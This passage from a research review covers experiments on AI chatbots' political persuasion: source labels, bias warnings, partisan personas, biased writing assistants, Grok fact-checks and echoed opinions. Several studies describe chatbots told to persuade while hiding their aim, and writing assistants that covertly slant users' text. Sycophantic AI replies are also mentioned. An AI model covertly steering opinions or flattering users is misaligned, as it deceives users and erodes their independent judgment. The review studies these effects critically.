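More researchers have kept the argument the same and changed its stated source. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes. They attributed the message to an expert AI model, attributed it to a human policy expert, or gave no source. The messages moved support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference. Messages labeled as AI-written moved support about 1 point less than those labeled as human-written (95% confidence interval: 2.9 points less to 0.8 more), and almost exactly as much as unlabeled ones. The data are from 2024, and the result may not apply to an ordinary chatbot because both labels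 included the word "expert".

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether people respond differently to GPT-4o when told they are talking to an AI or to an "expert". The model argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief. Their confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the labels. The "expert" label did not rule out a machine, and only 45% of people given it clearly described their partner as human afterwards. But those who thought they had talked to a human changed their beliefs about as much as those who suspected an AI.

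Two other studies found that labeling a chatbot as human can make it more persuasive. In *Artificial Influence?*, 1,690 Americans who held a false or unsupported belief talked with ChatGPT. The researchers told each person that their partner was ChatGPT, an expert or another survey participant who disagreed with them. The expert label was more persuasive than the fellow-participant label, but the ChatGPT label was not. The ChatGPT label also didn't work better among people who considered AI objective and knowledgeable. Goel (2025), one of the researchers, concludes in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* that the content may matter more than who seems to deliver it.

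Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that conversations about COVID-19 conspiracy theories reduced belief less when the partner was labelled as an AI. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points with the AI label and 13 with a human one. The researchers had expected the AI label to help, because people might feel less judged by a machine. The supposed human was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and the results were similar for all three. This is a rare comparison of a chatbot with a journalist, but since the student did just as well, people were probably responding to a human partner rather than to a journalist's authority.

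Participants also rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and this difference statistically accounted for much of the gap in persuasion. But they gave the ratings after the conversation, so people who had changed their minds may have rated their partner as more neutral because they had been persuaded. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. If those people were harder to persuade, excluding them made the human label look more persuasive than it was.

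Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Boissin's because health matters more to people and because people have become warier of AI. None of the four studies found that an AI label made an argument more persuasive, even though research cited by Ghosh and colleagues suggests that users may see chatbots as neutral or objective.

### Warnings about bias and motive

A chatbot might still lose influence if people stopped thinking of it as neutral. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans. Each held at least one of six beliefs that mainstream academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 had three rounds of conversation to talk them out of it, with instructions not to deceive them. Beforehand, the researchers randomly assigned each person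 to see one of four screens:

- a blank waiting screen
- a note that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to make them balanced
- a warning that ChatGPT's training text was skewed toward the other party's side
- a similar warning with facts about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of Altman with a politician from the other party

Among people who saw the blank screen, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points among those who saw the shorter partisan warning and 0.86 among those who saw the longer one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34% abandoned it after the blank screen and 22% after the longer warning.

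The chatbot had the same instructions in every group and no information about which screen people had seen, so the warnings could only have worked by changing how people saw the chatbot and responded to it. Part of its usual influence must therefore depend on people not seeing it as an opponent. People who saw the longer warning wrote more and argued back more, and there was little sign that they were ignoring the chatbot.

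The 28% measures only part of what a chatbot gains from seeming neutral, because some people who saw the blank screen already thought ChatGPT was biased against their party. This belief was more common among Republicans. Still, nearly three quarters of the effect remained after a direct warning that the chatbot favoured the other side. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that a conflicting cue from a party usually does not make policy information any less persuasive. In another experiment, however, after researchers reminded people of their party loyalties, information about the Affordable Care Act had half as much effect when it was presented uncivilly.

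Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than the general note about bias did. But Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, got a larger reduction from a warning that mentioned no party. They told people that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, and that someone can prompt them to persuade or to emphasise one side. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed either housing with GPT-4.1 or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and each chatbot had instructions to change their minds.

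The warnings cut persuasion by 48%, with a confidence interval from 37% to 60%. In points, the combined reduction was about 2 on a 100-point scale. Some people also learned which side their chatbot would argue, but this made no detectable further difference. The two studies' results may be compatible if motive is what matters. The general note in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment described a flaw that developers try to correct, while Orchinik and Rand's warnings described a possible attempt to manipulate.

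Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, distinguished the effect of labelling a chatbot as AI from the effect of revealing its motive. In their experiment, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. It moved people who saw no label by 12.6 points and those who saw a prominent AI label by 13.1. The label added almost no new information, since at least 98% of people in every group recognised that they had talked to a chatbot. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim, and moved only 6.3 points.

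| What people learned before the conversation | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|
| They were talking to an AI | None detected |
| ChatGPT's training text favours the other party | 23% |
| The same, plus its chief executive's political ties | 28% |
| Chatbots can have motives to persuade | 46% |
| This chatbot's aim and instructions | About 50% |

The rows come from four experiments on different subjects, so their exact order means little. The 46% figure excludes people who also learned which side their chatbot would argue. Warnings about an attempt to persuade produced the larger reductions, which suggests that people mind being manipulated more than they mind slanted training text.

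General trust in AI does not seem to explain these results. Orchinik and Rand's warning did not significantly lower that trust. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, by contrast, a passage about the unreliability of AI lowered people's trust in AI-generated information, but a misleading article influenced their reasoning about as much as before. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a 15-minute exercise in how language models work made people harder for an AI to persuade, but neither their trust in AI nor their self-reported AI literacy explained the change. Polls about trust in AI are therefore a poor guide to how much a chatbot can persuade someone.

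The political chatbots in these experiments all had instructions to persuade. An unsteered chatbot has no such instructions, so requiring companies to disclose them would not make a political lean that came from tuning any easier to notice.

### Chatbots that speak for a party

If people follow party cues, they should find it harder to dismiss a chatbot that speaks as a member of their own party. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue they cared about and wrote down their position. GPT-4.1 then replied as a supporter of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them.

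The chatbot's party made no detectable difference to people's own positions, even when a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them. It did change how they saw the parties. Compared with people who had talked with an agreeable chatbot from their own party, those who had talked with an agreeable one from the other party placed that party 11 points closer to their own view of the issue. The gap in their warmth toward the two parties was also 5 points smaller. People who had talked with a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them felt cooler toward their party. When the researchers asked again at least a month later, almost all of these differences had disappeared.

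The experiment made it hard for a party cue to work, because people had just committed themselves in writing on an issue they cared about, and an invented party member lacks a party leader's standing. People seem to have treated the chatbot as evidence of what the party's supporters think. This could matter indirectly, because people who follow party cues need to know where their party stands, and a chatbot can change what they believe about the party's position.

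### Knowledge and shared interests

Lupia and McCubbins argued that a speaker persuades only listeners who believe the speaker is knowledgeable and shares their interests. The warnings gave people reason to doubt that the chatbots shared their interests, yet between half and three quarters of the effect remained. The speaker in Lupia and McCubbins's model only calls an option better or worse. The chatbots also gave arguments, and the effect most likely remained because a good argument can persuade someone who distrusts its source.

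An argument is hard to separate completely from its source. If a chatbot states that rent caps reduced construction by a certain percentage in some city, a user who is persuaded without looking up the figure is following the chatbot as well as its argument.

Chatbots have a mixed record with their users on knowledge. Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they see inaccurate information at least sometimes. Chatbots may lose little influence as a result. Ghosh and colleagues point out that people who catch a chatbot's errors in their own field may still trust it in fields where they can't check.

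People may judge a source's interests by how often they have agreed with it. *The Bias-and-Expertise Model* uses this idea to explain why partisans follow their own leaders. Partisans who have agreed with a leader on earlier issues see that leader as less biased and give more weight to the leader's next position. This is only a conjecture, but if people judge chatbots the same way, a sycophantic chatbot could come to seem unbiased to users on both sides, and then have more influence when it did disagree with them.

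### Whether chatbots will come to seem partisan

Despite claims about "woke" chatbots, Republicans viewed AI more favourably than the public as a whole in an October poll reported in Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026). Overall, 46% of respondents viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably. But in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, Republicans who saw no warning were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. Some people evidently like AI but doubt that a particular chatbot is fair.

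Chatbots have a weak reputation as sources on politics. In Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 36% of voters thought candidates' information about themselves was more accurate than AI tools' answers, and only 14% thought the reverse. But journalists do not have a strong reputation either. Radcliffe and Burton (2026), in *Maybe America's trust problem isn't as dire as it looks*, report a poll in which 27% of Americans put a great deal or quite a bit of trust in public broadcasters and 22% in national television news, and no other source did better. The polls used different questions, so they can't rank chatbots against journalists, let alone clergy. A ranking would require a survey of how much the same people trust each one on political issues.

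Opinions of chatbots as political sources could still change easily, because few people have used them that way. In October 2026, 8% of American adults said they were using chatbots for information about the midterms (Van Green, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, 2026). The AP-NORC poll's higher figure of 21% included people who only planned to. Experience might improve chatbots' reputation. In *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas, people who used a chatbot built to be nonpartisan rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased.

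But a source's reputation can become partisan quickly. AP-NORC (2026) asked Americans whether they had at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies. Between 2024 and 2026, as the White House passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share with that much trust rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. Something similar could happen to a chatbot if its maker became closely tied to one party.

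DiGiuseppe and Robison think the process has begun. They point to Trump's complaints about "woke" AI, Democrats' concerns about bias against particular groups, AI companies' growing campaign donations and a "QuitGPT" movement among left-wing organisers. Their own warnings cited real donations and reduced persuasion in both parties, which shows that a critic would need to invent little. Republicans read that Altman had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

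If only one party turned against chatbots, the same answer could push the parties apart. Suppose a chatbot's correction would normally move everyone by 10 points, but Republicans come to see the chatbot as hostile. If that cut the correction's effect on them by 28%, they would move 7.2 points while Democrats moved 10, opening a 2.8-point gap between groups that started at the same position.

People might also switch to chatbots they consider friendly, much as some viewers choose Fox News. Each company would then have less influence over its political opponents. It might have more over its own users, but DiGiuseppe and Robison tested only warnings of bias against a person's party, so nobody knows whether a reputation for favouring that party would help. Goel expects that if trust in AI falls, people who want to keep their influence will put human names on text that a chatbot wrote.

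## Whether users pass on what chatbots tell them

A chatbot can influence people who never use one if its users pass on what it tells them. Users might repeat what it said in conversation, publish text it drafted, or question it during an online argument where anyone can read its answer. The evidence is strongest for drafted text and weakest for conversation.

### In conversation

Most persuasion experiments measure the opinions of the person who talked with the chatbot, not those of the people they talk to afterwards. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, added a second conversation. They recruited 83 people from student groups, and each spent about five minutes discussing with GPT-3.5 whether economic growth helps protect the environment. The chatbot opposed whatever they said, agreed with it, or gave an argument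 for each side. The participants then discussed the same question by text with a researcher who followed a script and whom they believed to be another participant.

| Chatbot | People | Changed their stance after the chatbot | Later replies to the person that expressed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed the user | 27 | 59% | 31% |
| Gave both sides | 29 | 31% | 39% |
| Agreed with the user | 27 | 33% | 49% |

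These groups are so small that 59% and 31% represent only 16 and nine people, and the difference between the opposing and agreeing chatbots was not statistically significant. The scripted partner disagreed at first and then moved toward consensus whatever the participant said, so the experiment can't show whether anyone passed on the chatbot's view. A direct test would give people chatbots with different slants, have them talk with partners who had not used one, and measure the partners' opinions.

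The number of people who repeat a chatbot's answer could matter more than the number who believe it. In the earlier invented example, 250,000 people asked a chatbot about a ballot measure and it persuaded 2% of them, or 5,000. If each of those 5,000 told two friends and persuaded 2% of the friends, they would add only 200 votes. If all 250,000 repeated the answer to two friends, including those the chatbot had not persuaded, they would add 10,000 votes at the same 2% rate.

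Better evidence exists that people pick up a chatbot's words. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts, keeping only unscripted conversation. It estimated how often speakers would have used the words ChatGPT uses unusually often if ChatGPT had not been released, based on other words whose use had followed a similar trend before the release. In science and technology podcasts, the use of "delve" was about 44% above that estimate 13 to 18 months after the release.

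In a separate experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot instructed to use particular words, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%.

If someone picked up "death tax" instead of "estate tax" in the same way, they would carry its framing into later conversations. But people may recognise a politically loaded term and avoid it, which they have no reason to do with "mug". Use of "delve" later fell below its expected level, around the time the public came to see it as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI also released a newer model for free at about that time, so it isn't clear which change caused the fall.

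### In text that a chatbot drafts

About 13% of the political messages in Zu's archives asked for help with writing. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on how such help affects the writer. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and had hidden instructions to favour one side.

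People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that it was good for society. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said it was good, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Even when the assistant contradicted people's own views, only 30% noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced. However, the assistant was heavily slanted, and the researchers did not ask for participants' opinions beforehand.

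A larger follow-up, Williams-Ceci and colleagues' *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found the same pattern in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Attitudes shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The suggestions had more effect when they appeared during writing than when people read them as ordinary text, perhaps because people come to think of an argument they helped write as their own. But according to Scientific American, attitudes also shifted among people who used none of the suggested text.

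Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. In Orchinik and Rand's study, by contrast, warnings cut persuasion in chatbot conversations by almost half. People may be less wary of a tool that completes their sentences than of a chatbot that argues with them.

Writers also accept text from assistants that have no political instructions. In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults each gave their view on three political proposals as a score, a list of reasons and a full paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph from the score, the list or the writer's own paragraph. The researchers told the writers to edit the new paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but the writers changed only 23% of the paragraphs,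 usually slightly. They preferred the AI's version to their own 63% of the time.

When the model had only the score, it took the position from the writer but had to choose every reason and the framing itself. Writers still left most of those paragraphs unchanged. They filtered very little, whereas Katz hoped that opinion leaders would act as critics who filter what the media tell them.

Readers who did not know about the AI thought its paragraphs came from people with more extreme opinions (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confidence (by 7.8 points), but less anger. In a later study, 7,996 readers moved 1.4 points further toward the position in an AI paragraph than toward the position in a human-written one. This is direct evidence of a small effect on third parties. The effect helps whichever side the user is on, so it would shift overall opinion only if one side used the tools more or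 got better text from them.

A model may also shift the position a post expresses. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to draft or improve posts on 13 disputed topics without changing the writer's meaning. All nine tilted posts on some topics, for example toward gun control and against atheism. When Google's Gemma 3 improved posts, it made them more favourable to every subject except atheism. Those subjects included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so some of the tilt looks like a general tendency to make posts more positive rather than a political lean.

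Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled what happens when people on a social network read one another's edited posts. Each person keeps some attachment to their first opinion:

new opinion = s × first opinion + (1 − s) × average of the edited posts they read

Stubbornness (s) runs from 0 to 1. In an invented example, everyone starts at 0.50 on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way toward 0.80. A single edit changes a post from 0.50 to 0.53. With a stubbornness of 0.2, opinion settles at about 0.59, because people absorb the edited posts and write new ones, which the AI edits again. With a stubbornness of 0.5 it settles at only 0.53, and at 0.8 it barely moves. The network amplifies the AI's tilt only if people are quite willing to follow one another. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated the spread on real network data but did not observe it among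 real users.

### In answers posted publicly

On X, a user who doubts a post can tag Grok, and its answer appears in the thread for others to read. Indicator's *Grok is this true* reports that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to the chatbot in its first six months on the platform. The figures Noah Smith cited on such requests come from *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), which also reports that fact-checking made up 7.6% of all interactions with Grok and Perplexity.

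The revised version of *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) compares Grok with professional fact-checkers on 188 posts, up from 100. Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). The gap was larger in the earlier version.

In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. However, Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when it came from Perplexity, so Grok, at least, already works partly as a party cue. The people who asked Grok for fact-checks were also much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity.

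Older research also found that readers accept fact-checks from AI. In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (2024), Chae and Tewksbury ran three experiments with 3,978 people and found that fact-checks still helped those who knew AI was involved. Accepting AI fact-checks is a problem when the AI is wrong or unsure. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues found that these fact-checks can leave people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Breaking news is a particular risk. For *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), DFRLab examined about 130,000 posts and found inaccurate and contradictory answers.

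Grok's answer is often the only fact-check in a thread on X. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. X displayed a Community Note, a correction that users write and rate, on only 3.3% of the posts people had questioned. The typical note appeared more than seven hours after the first request, while Grok usually replied in about a minute. Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Some users tag Grok to mock the person who posted rather than to ask a sincere question.

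In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025 and found that Grok's replies typically reached few people. About three quarters of users called on it only once. About 12.5% of requests concerned a debate, such as "Who is right?", and in those Grok was asked to settle a dispute in front of a small audience. Because the replies are public, the person who asked can't leave out the parts that don't suit them, as they could when retelling a private chat.

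X also offers an "Explain this post" feature, which uses Grok to add context. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran the feature's published instructions on posts about abortion. Grok's context supported posts opposing abortion more often than posts defending abortion rights. The researchers traced the difference to one of X's guidelines, so a single instruction from a platform can influence how people read one another's posts.

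### Political discussion after ChatGPT's release

If chatbots influence what people write, political discussion might have changed after ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, looked for a change in r/politics, the largest political forum on Reddit. They scored nearly 6.9 million posts and comments from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), based on the phrases each party uses in Congress. They compared the three months before the release with the three months after, and subtracted the change between the same periods a year earlier.

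Wang and colleagues conclude that the release made liberal users more liberal and conservative users more conservative, while comments became less hostile. Comments that a detector identified as AI-written were more likely to echo the post they answered, which could be sycophancy. The estimated shifts are about 0.003 on the two-point scale, which they consider substantial because most comments score very close to zero.

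A before-and-after comparison also picks up the effects of other events at the time. The midterm elections took place three weeks before the release, and a congressional committee referred Donald Trump for prosecution three weeks after it. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with false release dates and found no similar polarisation, so a long-running trend is a less likely explanation. But their regression results suggest a more serious problem.

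| Average change in score from before to after late November | Liberal users | Conservative users |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22, the comparison year | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| 2022–23, the year of the release | −0.0001 | −0.0003 |
| Difference, attributed to ChatGPT | −0.0030 | +0.0026 |

Neither group moved much when ChatGPT came out. Nearly all of the estimated effect comes from the year before, when both groups moved toward the centre. That could easily be an artefact of how the study sorted people. It classed users as liberal or conservative by their comments from June to the end of November 2021, which includes the whole "before" period of the comparison year. Someone who happened to use a few liberal phrases that autumn would count as liberal and then drift back to their usual score in December. Compared with that drift, the lack of movement a year later would look like polarisation starting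 when ChatGPT came out, even if ChatGPT had no effect.

### When agreement comes from one source

Hearing the same opinion from several people is normally a good reason to take it more seriously. Suppose five acquaintances each have a 70% chance of being right about what a ballot measure would do, and the two possible answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If all five reach the same view independently, the chance that they are right is about 99%. If all five are repeating one chatbot that is right 70% of the time, the chance is still 70%.

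The listener may have no way to tell these cases apart. Readers of the *Sun* could see that they had all read the same front page, but chatbot users each get a differently worded answer in a private conversation. Yakura and colleagues describe language models as collapsing many voices into one, and the listener then hears that voice from friends, coworkers and strangers who seem unconnected. If rival chatbots give much the same answers, as the convergence argument holds, even people who use different chatbots are not fully independent sources.

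In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people who saw an AI agent accept a persuader's argument found that argument more convincing, and changed their own attitudes more, than people who saw the agent resist it.

Readers in the experiments by Röttger and colleagues judged AI-assisted paragraphs to be more alike than human-written ones on most measures. A council that gets 500 AI-assisted letters making the same point about a rent cap may conclude that residents arrived at it separately. The letters show that 500 people cared enough to send one, but the reasons in them may have come from the model. If those reasons contain a mistake, all the letters will repeat it, whereas independent writers would have made different mistakes, which a careful reader could find by comparing the letters.
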